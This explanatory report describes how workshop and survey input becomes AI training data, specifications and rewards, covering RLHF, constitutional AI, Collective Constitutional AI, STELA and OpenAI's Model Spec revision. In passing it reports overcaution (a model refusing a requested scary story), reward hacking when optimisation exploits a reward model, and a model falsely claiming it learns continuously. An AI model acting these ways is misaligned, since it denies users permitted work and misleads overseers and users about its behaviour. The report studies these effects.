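# Turning community input into training data, behavioural specifications and reward signals for AI

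## What has to happen before a model can learn from what a community said?

AI developers sometimes ask the public, or the particular people a system will affect, how the system should behave. They hold workshops, run online consultations, or ask a group what is wrong with a model's outputs. This produces qualitative input, such as stories, reasons, objections, and principles that one participant proposes and another qualifies. A language model can read a transcript if someone pastes it into the prompt, but the effect lasts only as long as the conversation. To change the model itself, a developer has to train it, and training needs narrower material, such as an answer to imitate or a score to increase. Translation is the whole process of turning what people said into that material.

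Training on the workshop transcript as plain text would not be enough, because the model would only learn to produce more workshop talk. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of how a model behaves when it has only learned to continue text. An untuned version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, received the first words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday.

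Qualitative input might become any of four things that developers can use. A labelled dataset pairs each input with the output or category that someone thought was right for it. A behavioural specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave. Preference labels record which of two responses someone preferred, usually without the reason. Evaluation criteria, often written as a rubric, list what an output should contain or avoid so that a person or another model can score it.

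### How each form acts on a model

Models learn from labelled data through supervised training. For a language model, the typical item is a question with a good answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that answer. The calculation is the same as in the first phase of training, on a huge amount of general text, except that developers leave the question out of it so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. Lambert reports that soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were among the best available. His present rule of thumb is around a million prompts, and large machine-written sets now work best on most tasks. A few hundred examples from a workshop would have little effect if a developer simply added them to a set that size.

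Writing ideal answers is also slow, and there may be no single right answer for qualities such as politeness or tone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore uses comparisons. A model that has already had supervised training produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices are used to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The original model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,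 used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The link between picks and numbers is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

Here a and b are two responses to one prompt, and P is the probability that a rater chooses a. The reward model gives them the scores r_a and r_b, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If a scores 1 point higher than b, P is about 73 per cent, and if it scores 3 points higher, P is about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

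The formula limits what a community can express in two ways. First, it uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A group that finds both responses unacceptable therefore has no way to record that, since one of them must win. Second, the size of the difference reflects how often raters chose response a, not how much they minded response b. If nine in ten raters choose a, the difference that fits is about 2.2, whether those nine were outraged by b or barely minded it.

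The reward model only approximates human judgment, so the last step includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the optimisation tends to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, the best known, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, so they still need input in the form of choices.

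A behavioural specification cannot affect a model without some method for applying it. The best-documented method is constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote short principles in ordinary English and used them in two stages. In the first, they gave prompts designed to draw out harmful answers to a model that would help with any request. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The rewritten answers became data for supervised training.

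In the second stage, the newly trained model produced two responses to each prompt. A separate model, the judge, received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers used the probability it assigned to each letter as a preference label. The rest of the procedure was ordinary reinforcement learning from feedback, with human labels for helpfulness and machine labels for harmlessness.

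The second stage used sixteen principles to produce 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, an average of more than 11,000 per principle. Bai and colleagues had chosen the principles ad hoc, for research purposes, and said that a larger set of stakeholders ought to redevelop them. Anthropic later tried this in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*).

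Finally, developers can use evaluation criteria without changing a model, for example by scoring two versions against a rubric and releasing the better one. But since late 2024 they have increasingly used rubric scores as training rewards for tasks where answers can't simply be checked for correctness. Lambert reproduces an instruction for generating such rubrics for science questions, which specifies seven to twenty items per question, weighted 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A model judge then applies the rubrics. Lambert puts the price of a human preference judgment at about a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent, which explains much of the method's appeal. Because of this price difference, developers also have no financial reason to consult the people behind the criteria again once the criteria exist.

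### Definition first, instrument second

All four forms substitute something countable for something people care about. Political scientists have had to do this for decades with concepts like democracy, and AI researchers now borrow the account of it that Adcock and Collier (2001) give in *Measurement Validity*. Their central argument is that researchers should separate disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how well someone has measured it.

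*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, adapts the scheme. It starts with the background concept, the loose collection of all the meanings people attach to a word. Systematisation narrows this to an explicit definition that connects the concept to things one can observe. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, such as guidelines for annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule. Application uses the instrument on actual outputs to produce measurements.

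The running example is text that demeans social groups. To systematise it, a team might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then look for linguistic patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measure is the number of times these patterns occur. To operationalise it, the team has to decide who will count them. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be demeaned, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training. A colleague reviewing the result might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs, which is a fault in the definition that more careful counting would not fix.

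People can argue about a definition without knowing how to program, so Wallach and colleagues see defining a concept separately from building the instrument that measures it as an opening for people outside the field, including members of marginalised communities, to press for the meanings they think important. A team that goes straight to building a classifier still chooses among meanings, but the choice is hard for outsiders to see because few of them can read the instrument. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, took up the suggestion with blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states, who helped to define what makes a picture of a guide cane or a snake boat appropriate before anyone automated the scoring. Communities can also use images to define a concept. In *Measuring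 Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), each community defined how it wished to appear by curating a library of about 400 annotated photographs.

Construct validity concerns whether an instrument measures what it should. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes establishing it as showing, in several different ways, that the measurements are meaningful and useful. The measurements should look plausible, cover everything relevant in the concept, and avoid picking up other things by accident. They should also agree with sound measurements of the same concept, predict what the concept ought to predict, and support what researchers already have reason to believe about it. The consequences of using them count as well. Validity is always a matter of degree. It is separate from reliability, the tendency of an instrument to give the same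 reading twice, because an instrument can consistently measure the wrong thing.

Their most telling case comes from American hospitals. Programmes for patients with complex conditions used software to find those with the greatest need for care, and the software measured need by the cost of care. Black patients had cost far less in the past than other patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one system researchers examined, only 18 per cent of the patients selected for extra help were Black. The designers had a defensible concept of need and accurate cost figures, but cost was a poor measure of need.

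A poor measurement does more harm in training than in an evaluation, where it misleads whoever relies on the results. A reward model is also a measuring instrument, and optimisation pushes the model being trained towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained for too long. Their models became harsh with users or added stock reassurance, telling people who had asked hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

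The measurement framework is of limited use in community work because it requires a clear definition to test the instrument against, and communities do not always have one. Jacobs and Wallach accept that some concepts, including fairness, have several conflicting meanings and that no single measure will capture them all. They advise stating which meaning the measure uses and treating the choice as an argument about values. This makes the choice visible but does not settle who should make it.

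### One remark in four forms

An invented example shows what happens to a single contribution. Suppose that in a workshop on a health chatbot, a man who nursed his mother through her last weeks says this:

> "It was three in the morning and I asked it whether she should be that sleepy on the morphine. It told me to consult a healthcare professional. I'd had professionals all day. Don't ever fob people off like that. Unless her breathing's going, then obviously yes, tell me to ring someone, and tell me that first."

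| Form | What the remark might become | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dataset | A night-time question about a drowsy patient on morphine, with a written answer that explains what is usual and which signs are dangerous | The context; something of the tone he wanted | The speaker, his reason and his anger; the exception too, unless someone writes a second example about failing breathing |
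| Behavioural specification | "Answer the question before suggesting professional help, unless someone may be in immediate danger; in that case give the emergency advice first" | The exception; the reason, if the drafter adds it | The speaker, the context, the anger |
| Preference label | For this question, the direct answer beats the referral | The direction of his judgment in one case | The speaker, the reason, the strength of feeling, the exception |
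| Evaluation criteria | "Explains whether drowsiness is expected" (+5); "refers the user elsewhere without answering" (−2); "puts emergency advice first if breathing is failing" (+5) | The exception; a number in place of his anger | The speaker, the reason, most of the context |

Before anyone could write the third or fourth row, somebody would have to decide what counts as "fobbing off", including whether half an answer followed by a referral does. That is systematisation, and the man could help with it in five minutes if anyone asked him. Setting the weight of −2 is part of operationalisation. A drafter picked that number, quite possibly from a scale that allowed nothing lower, so it is not a record of how strongly the man felt, although it looks like one.

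The translation also adds things the speaker did not say. The speaker was talking about a night when there was nobody else to ask, but the written rule also covers tax questions and sick dogs. Because constitutional AI draws rules at random, this one would also help decide comparisons that have nothing to do with illness. As He and colleagues note, the method includes no explicit check on whether a rule applies to the case at hand. The preference label has a different fault. The direct answer is probably longer and warmer than the referral, so a reward model could learn from this pair that people prefer length. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems with preference training. To teach the actual point, a developer would need many pairs in which length and warmth vary independently, and some in which the referral rightly wins.

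Some of these losses are avoidable. A dataset can include a column for the speaker's circumstances, and a specification can give reasons beside its rules. The standard reward model, however, takes only a prompt and a response as input, so it cannot use that column. Specifications and rubrics best preserve what this man said because they can state an exception in one clause, while a written example best preserves the scene. A preference label preserves the least per item. Preference labels are better suited to judgments that people can make reliably but cannot put into words, and this man put his into words.

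Two design traditions raise a concern beyond accuracy, because they hold that taking part should give people power over the result. Participatory design grew out of labour organising in workplaces, and *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes its purpose as equalising power between designers and the people who have a stake in the design. Design justice, a more recent movement, asks that the communities which bear the consequences of a design lead the work on it. Critics have long complained of exercises that give participants no power. The carer in the example had his say in the workshop, but whoever defined "fobbing off" and chose the −2 had more influence on the chatbot. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* similarly distinguishes people who only supply labels, by rating outputs on dimensions that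 researchers have fixed in advance, from participants, who have authority over the categories.

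## How do public statements become the rules a model is trained on?

The carer in the health chatbot workshop was invented, but a real experiment in 2023 used the opinions of about a thousand people to train a model. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, and they published most of the decisions they made along the way. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe the result was the first large language model tuned on principles supplied by a public. The team kept Anthropic's constitutional AI method unchanged and replaced the company's list of principles with the public's.

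### Who could speak, and in what form

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The team also admitted only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. Huang and colleagues doubt that the filter biased the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than talking and reading about generative AI, so the participants represented Americans who already followed the subject.

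The participants gave their views on Polis, an open-source platform for large consultations. Polis shows each participant short statements by other people, and the participant votes Agree, Disagree or Pass / Unsure on each. Participants could also write their own statements, in this case only after voting on 30. They could not discuss the statements, so nobody could ask the person who wrote one what it meant, or offer to accept it with an exception. A detail like the carer's three in the morning would not have fitted this format. Each participant had to arrive at a free-standing rule alone, so participants did the first part of the translation themselves, before any researcher worked on the material.

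The team added 21 "seed" statements as examples of usable statements, because pilot participants without them had been confused about what to propose. Seven came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the outcome, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Still, nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar submissions. Some of those ideas, such as not harming anyone, would surely have come up anyway, but participants who wanted to propose them found them already listed in the team's words.

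### Moderation, and what counted as feasible

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements were left, about a quarter. CIP moderated them alone, using criteria set in advance, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post that preceded the paper. CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where it could, it repaired a statement instead of deleting it. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

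CIP also removed statements that it judged technically infeasible or that concerned the product's capabilities more than its values. These included "The AI should report illegal activity" and a statement that the AI should be up to date with current events. In 2023, the model could not report anything to anyone, and no principle for choosing between responses would give it current news. Anthropic's own constitution included a principle against responses implying that the model could do anything in the world other than write a response.

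The moderators' judgement was soon out of date. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the models of March 2024, describes systems that developers could connect to search tools and build into other software, and that Anthropic had trained thoroughly to use such tools. A model with access to an email account can report a crime. Whether it should, on how much evidence, to whom, and whether it should warn the user first are questions about values, which the consultation was meant to ask. A participant had raised them in 2023, and the moderators closed them as an engineering matter. The moderators could easily have kept such statements in a separate list, marked "not possible yet", with any votes they had received.

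The filter missed at least one public request for an ability the model lacked. One principle in the final constitution favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", although the model could not learn from its conversations. Training led the model to claim this ability anyway. When the researchers asked the finished model whether it could learn new things, it answered that its design let it continuously learn and improve. A comparison model, trained on Anthropic's constitution, replied more accurately that it could not.

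### The vote

Polis groups participants by how they vote. A statistical method, principal components analysis, places people who vote alike near one another on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map. It found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people in the raw data, which still included some participants whom the team later removed as invalid. The group-aware consensus (GAC) of a statement s is the product of the estimated rates of agreement in the groups:

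GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The rates are estimates because each participant voted on only some of the statements. The formula counts only agreement, so a "Pass / Unsure" vote lowers a statement's score as much as a "Disagree" vote.

To set a cut-off, the team then counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the public's statements in order of consensus until they also contained 95 ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723. The threshold therefore reflects the length of a company document rather than a standard of public support. The team matched that length because it did not know whether training would work on a constitution of a very different size. Huang and colleagues accept that there was no true reference point. They mention an alternative that would have needed no cut-off, which is to keep every statement and sample the popular ones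 more often during training.

Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and it just fails. If 86 per cent of each group agree, the score is about 0.74 and the statement passes, although average support is almost the same. If 95 per cent of the larger group but only 40 per cent of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.38 and the statement falls far short, even though roughly three quarters of all participants support it. Even if one group is unanimous, a little over 72 per cent of the other must agree. A tenth of all participants could therefore block a statement that everyone else supports, if they all belonged to the smaller group.

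This gives a minority a veto over rules it dislikes, provided it is large enough, and votes consistently enough, for the algorithm to recognise it as a group. A minority spread across both groups gets no such protection. If 50 people in the sample used wheelchairs, and all 50 objected to a statement that everyone else liked, agreement would fall to about 95 per cent in each group and the statement would still pass with a score of 0.90. Because the veto can only block rules, it also doesn't help anyone who wants a rule that others do not care about. The public constitution contains a principle on disability because people without disabilities voted for it too.

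*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with law, calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. The people who lose must indeed live with whatever passes, but this description understates how much support a statement needed and misses the selection rule's main drawback, which is that it leaves out anything contested. The median statement scored 0.70, so at least half of the 275 failed. Huang and colleagues' examples of low overall agreement include "AI should not give advice", "AI should have emotion", "AI should be an ordained minister" and a statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The appendix also lists two "conflicting public statements" that split the opinion groups, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were the team's own seeds.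 The team had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, on subjects including free speech, historical injustice, marginalised communities and support for democracy. None of the eight reached the constitution, although a separate submission on conspiracy theories did.

Huang and colleagues read the results as a sign of common ground that might cross partisan divides. The evidence for agreement does not depend on the cut-off, since the median gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points across all 275 statements. But the agreement partly reflects what people chose to write, as hardly anyone votes against a statement like "The AI should be kind". Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to carry it out, and participants never saw an example of model behaviour that could have revealed such a disagreement.

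### Merging and rewording

Three people independently grouped statements that seemed to repeat one another, settled their differences by discussion, and wrote combined versions. The team then rewrote the resulting statements as 75 principles in the form that constitutional AI uses, an instruction to a judge that begins "Choose the response that".

| Statements submitted | After moderation or merging | Principle used in training |
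|---|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | Unchanged | "Choose the response that is most respectful" |
| "Never sexually harass" | "The AI should never sexually harass users" | "…least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |
| "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference"; "AI should not encourage racism"; "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" (a seed) | One sentence containing all three bans | "…least encourages racism or sexism, says racist or sexist things, or discriminates […]" |
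| "AI should be good oriented"; "AI should only be used as a tool for good"; "The AI should contribute to the good of humans" | One sentence about an AI that is oriented, and contributes, to the good | "…most oriented towards the good, and that most contributes to the good of humans" |

The team tried hard to change little, and most of the merging is unremarkable. But the last row loses some of the original meaning, because the statement that AI should only be used as a tool for good was a demand on the people who own and use it, while the merged principle is a demand on the model. The row on racism combines three bans, which a judge could have applied one at a time, into a single comparison with three parts. That comparison gives no way to rank a response that makes a sexist joke against one that helps a landlord turn away gay tenants.

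Merging also sets how much each idea counts. Because principles are drawn at random, an idea that appears in eight of them influences about eight times as many comparisons as an idea that appears in one. The team removed duplicates so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, since participants who repeated an idea had often not seen the earlier version. But twelve statements about honesty and accuracy became eight principles, and three about disability became one. Those proportions reflect how finely the editors divided each theme. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and was not sure it had made the right trade-off.

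### From a duty to a comparison

Changing "should" to "most" alters what the rule can do. If both responses harass the user, both fail a rule that the AI should not harass people, but a judge asked to compare them picks the milder one, and training makes it more likely relative to the other. If neither response harasses the user, both satisfy the "should" rule, but the judge must still prefer one. A comparison also sets no point at which a response is respectful enough, so training can keep rewarding ever more respectful responses.

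One of the public's principles reads "Choose the response that is least scary". The researchers asked both models for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote it, and the model trained on the public's constitution apologised and declined. The person who proposed the rule may well have been thinking of an AI that frightens people who have not asked for it. A duty to avoid frightening users could have included an exception for those who ask, as the carer's rule about referrals included one for failing breathing, but a one-line instruction to choose the "least scary" response cannot include one.

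Comparisons work well for qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity and kindness, because "The AI should be kind" doesn't help a judge choose between two fairly kind answers. They work much less well for prohibitions. In two principles, the team tried to keep a prohibition by adding a second sentence, such as an instruction not to choose responses that show users how to harm themselves, but that doesn't help when both responses do.

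The vaguest principles leave nearly all the interpretation to the judge. Examples from the public constitution include choosing the response that is "more convenient", "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile", or that "has the most good qualities". Even if a thousand people vote for the last of these, they haven't settled which qualities are good, and two models might well apply the principle differently. The team considered a template that asked for the response most consistent with a given statement, which would at least have kept the participants' own words. It rejected this template because it knew that the existing style of principle worked in training.

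Two training decisions also mattered, and participants had no part in either. The team used the same prompts for both models and had not written them with the public's principles in mind. Anthropic later said this was likely a mistake, because some of those principles had little bearing on the prompts and so could teach the model little. The team also found the first versions of both models "annoying". When a tester typed "hey", one apologised for its harmful previous responses. The training data had contained too much about harmlessness, so the engineers gave that material less weight until human evaluators found the balance better. The weighting affected the models' manner more than the team had expected. In its December 2023 policy memo, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told policymakers that the method puts public input "directly" into AI models. That overstates it, because moderators,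 editors, a template and the weighting of the training data all affected how the input reached the models.

### How the two models differed

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, called the standard constitution, and kept everything else the same. By the researchers' count, about half of the concepts in the two documents overlap. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often asks for good behaviour than warns against bad. It has no counterpart to Anthropic's principles against giving medical, legal or financial advice. A seed statement along those lines was left out, as was the proposal that AI should give no advice at all.

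The two models scored almost the same on tests of ability. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4 for the standard model, and 85.6 per cent against 85.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The clearest difference was in bias, as measured by BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small. The public model was less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, a released model of the same size, on only six of the nine dimensions. Only one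 model was trained on each constitution, so the results cannot show how much two models trained on the same constitution would have differed by chance.

OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of various groups of Americans. For every political group, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to the group's than the standard model's were. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining to give an opinion more often, probably because of its principles on impartiality. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot that stays out of politics, and a model that does so will answer surveys differently from any of these groups.

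Human raters also talked to the models and chose between their responses, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The team used these choices to calculate Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. The public model scored 6 for helpfulness and the standard model scored 8, which is no real difference. The standard model scored 22 points higher on the other scale, which the paper labels inconsistently. The text calls it harmlessness, which would make the standard model slightly safer, but then reports that people found that model slightly more helpful. The table of scores calls it harmfulness, which would make the standard model slightly worse. Anthropic's earlier post had reported no significant difference. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100, so the difference is small whichever label is right.

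None of these tests measures whether the model's behaviour is consistent with the public's preferences, which was the experiment's goal. Huang and colleagues state that they had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, and offer examples instead, from prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was not, while the standard model declined to take a view. That fits the public's liking for facts. But on climate change, the public model first disclaimed any judgement and then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus, which reads like two unranked principles, on impartiality and on facts, whose conflict the team had left the model to resolve.

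Another of their examples is weaker than they suggest. They asked each model whether it agreed with the principle against giving information without high confidence in its validity. The main text quotes the public model agreeing that accuracy should be a high priority. In the rest of the answer, which is in the appendix, the model argues against the principle on the grounds that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency. Even full agreement would not show that the model follows the principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, still listed how closely a model follows any particular principle as something nobody had investigated.

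### What became of the public constitution

Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise. It reported in March 2024 that Claude's constitution now included an instruction to be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities, and that most of the other principles were the ones it had published in May 2023. The addition filled a gap in the constitution. Anthropic still had the final say, since it chose which of the public's 75 principles to adopt and did not have to adopt any.

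In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasons as well as its wishes. When it published the document, Anthropic said that a list of standalone principles was no longer enough because models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. It had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and expected to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology in future. It mentioned no public consultation. Lawfare, a website on law and security, left open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to change it.

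Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. This qualitative input came from far more people than took part in the 2023 experiment. The Anthropic team responsible for such research says it turns its findings into changes in Claude's behaviour. However, the users described hopes and fears but did not propose rules or vote on them, and Anthropic decides how to act on their answers.

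The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) kept the voting method in *Community Models*, an open-source successor in which three communities wrote constitutions through Polis and group-aware consensus. The software has a model draft an answer, check it against the community's constitution and revise it, without retraining the model. One community, the Second Life Project, is made up of people returning to society after long prison terms. Its constitution put advice from a lawyer ahead of contact with a parole officer, because ordinary advice can put people on parole at risk. None of the 75 principles in the American public's 2023 constitution is as specific, which suggests that its vagueness came partly from asking everyone at once, as well as from the voting rule. CIP still found that people easily agreed that a model should be fair or respectful but struggled to say what that meant for its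 behaviour. It also found that members made little use of the finished chatbots.

### Rules from conversation

Google DeepMind researchers tried a slower method at about the same time. For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latinas and Latinos, and Southeast Asians. In eight moderated 90-minute discussions, participants considered sample exchanges with a chatbot, as people did in OpenAI's later consultation, and explained what was wrong with them. The researchers deliberately chose borderline samples to prompt discussion.

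Two of the researchers then separately turned the remarks into draft rules. When a participant complained that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the draft rule was that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Rules from different groups against assuming the user's preferences became one rule against assuming anything about the user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user had stated it. A rule stayed in even if only one researcher had noticed it, so a single person's remark could become a rule, whereas Polis would have required broad support in every opinion group. The final set has 38 rules, and some keep qualifications that the public constitution lacks. One is that the chatbot should give several perspectives on political questions but also make clear when the facts strongly favour one side, which might have prevented the public model's confusion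 about the climate.

When Bergman and colleagues sorted rules by theme, about a fifth of the entries for their own set concerned impartiality, while none of those for Anthropic's 2023 constitution did. The public constitution also puts more emphasis on impartiality than Anthropic's does. The two exercises used very different procedures and involved different Americans, so their agreement on this omission is better evidence of a real public preference than either result alone.

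STELA gave participants more room to explain their reasons but less control over the wording. Participants did not propose rules or vote on them, and Bergman and colleagues say the process was not fully participatory. To check that the rules were faithful to the discussions, the researchers showed them to four outside experts with quotations from participants. The participant who had found the chatbot judgmental and mean did not check the rule that came from that complaint.

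## How are rules inferred from people's reactions to examples?

To infer rules from reactions, researchers ask participants only to judge particular responses, and someone else then writes a rule that fits the judgments. STELA did this with the remarks of 44 people, whereas Collective Constitutional AI asked participants to propose the rules themselves. Participants who only judge responses don't have to foresee every case a rule will cover, but the person writing the rule has to guess how broadly each participant meant a reaction to apply.

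In 2025 OpenAI used this method with about a thousand people to revise its Model Spec, the behavioural specification for its models. The Spec is a long public document divided into short sections, most of which state a rule, give examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses, and carry a level of authority that determines who can override them. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, for instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but no user can override the rule against giving instructions for biological weapons.

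### Four responses and a text box

According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person worked through 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer.

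Participants saw four responses to each prompt. OpenAI generated three to cover different realistic opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made rubric items and wrote their own. This provides much more information than an ordinary preference label. The carer from the morphine example could have ranked the direct answer first, described the night he spent with his mother, and added a rubric item about failing breathing.

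But he could have done so only if OpenAI had included a prompt about a dying patient. Participants in the 2023 experiment could raise any subject in a statement, whereas these participants reacted to subjects that OpenAI chose, and the company acknowledges that its selection shaped the feedback. In the August 2025 exercise, participants also reacted only to behaviour, and OpenAI did not ask anyone to comment on the Spec or on a proposed change to it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions that participants in earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, had reviewed proposed rules as well.

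### Turning the Spec into a ranking

To compare the participants' rankings with the Spec, which is written in prose, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker. This model judge received the Spec and the same four responses, and ranked the responses by how well they followed the Spec. Drafting rules required hundreds of thousands of rankings, too many for staff who knew each clause's intended meaning to produce by hand.

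With GPT-5 Thinking as the judge, participants agreed with the Ranker about 80 per cent of the time on average. To see where they disagreed, OpenAI had the same model grade each conversation's relevance to each section of the Spec from 1 to 5, then calculated agreement for each section from the conversations graded 5. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

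OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec, but the 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence for that than it looks. If it measures agreement about pairs of responses, two random rankings would agree half the time on average. Participants also disagreed with one another, so no single ranking could have matched them all. More seriously, GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data about human preferences, so when it ranked a response as people did, it may have been relying on that training rather than applying the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would help to show how much difference the Spec made.

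The Spec's wording can also be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI gives the example that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead different readers to different rankings. A disagreement between the participants and the Ranker could therefore mean that people disliked a rule or that the Ranker had misinterpreted it. OpenAI made a similar distinction between its proposed changes. A "clarification" reworded a clause that already agreed with participants but could be read another way, while a "change of principle" altered what the clause required. The company was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy of authority.

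### Drafting by machine and by hand

OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes, and both concentrated on the biggest gaps. One was a fully automated loop in which a reasoning model examined the rankings and written explanations, looked for patterns of disagreement and proposed new wording. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the responses again under the amended Spec, and the loop kept the proposals that brought the new rankings closer to the participants'. One version gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and another gave it one conversation at a time to consider finer points. The two versions produced much the same proposals.

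In the human-first loop, a researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then recorded whether each of the participants' explanations supported the intention behind a proposal, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated loop missed. OpenAI attributes the difference to nuance and creative reasoning. How the loop selected proposals may also have contributed, since a rule that matters in only a few conversations barely changes average agreement, however much it matters in those few. But one researcher cannot read everything, and OpenAI expects the human-first method to work poorly as the number of participants grows.

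The tests also measured different things. The automated loop tested whether new wording changed one model's rankings, so a proposal could pass because of how that model happened to interpret it. OpenAI accepts that another base model might have led to different results. The human-first check is better evidence of what people meant because it used their own reasons, but those reasons concerned single conversations. Someone who wanted a gentler answer to one distressed user may not endorse a rule for all such users. OpenAI writes that finding out would require going back to people with the proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. Participants never validated the final proposals, and OpenAI concedes that its interpretation may not match their intent.

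### What reached the published Spec

OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical questions such as whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions. The research team kept rewording the proposals during the discussion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which anyone at the company can propose a change and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

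Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report the same adopted change and the same two rejected ones. Comparing the Spec before and after the exercise suggests that OpenAI adopted two more changes.

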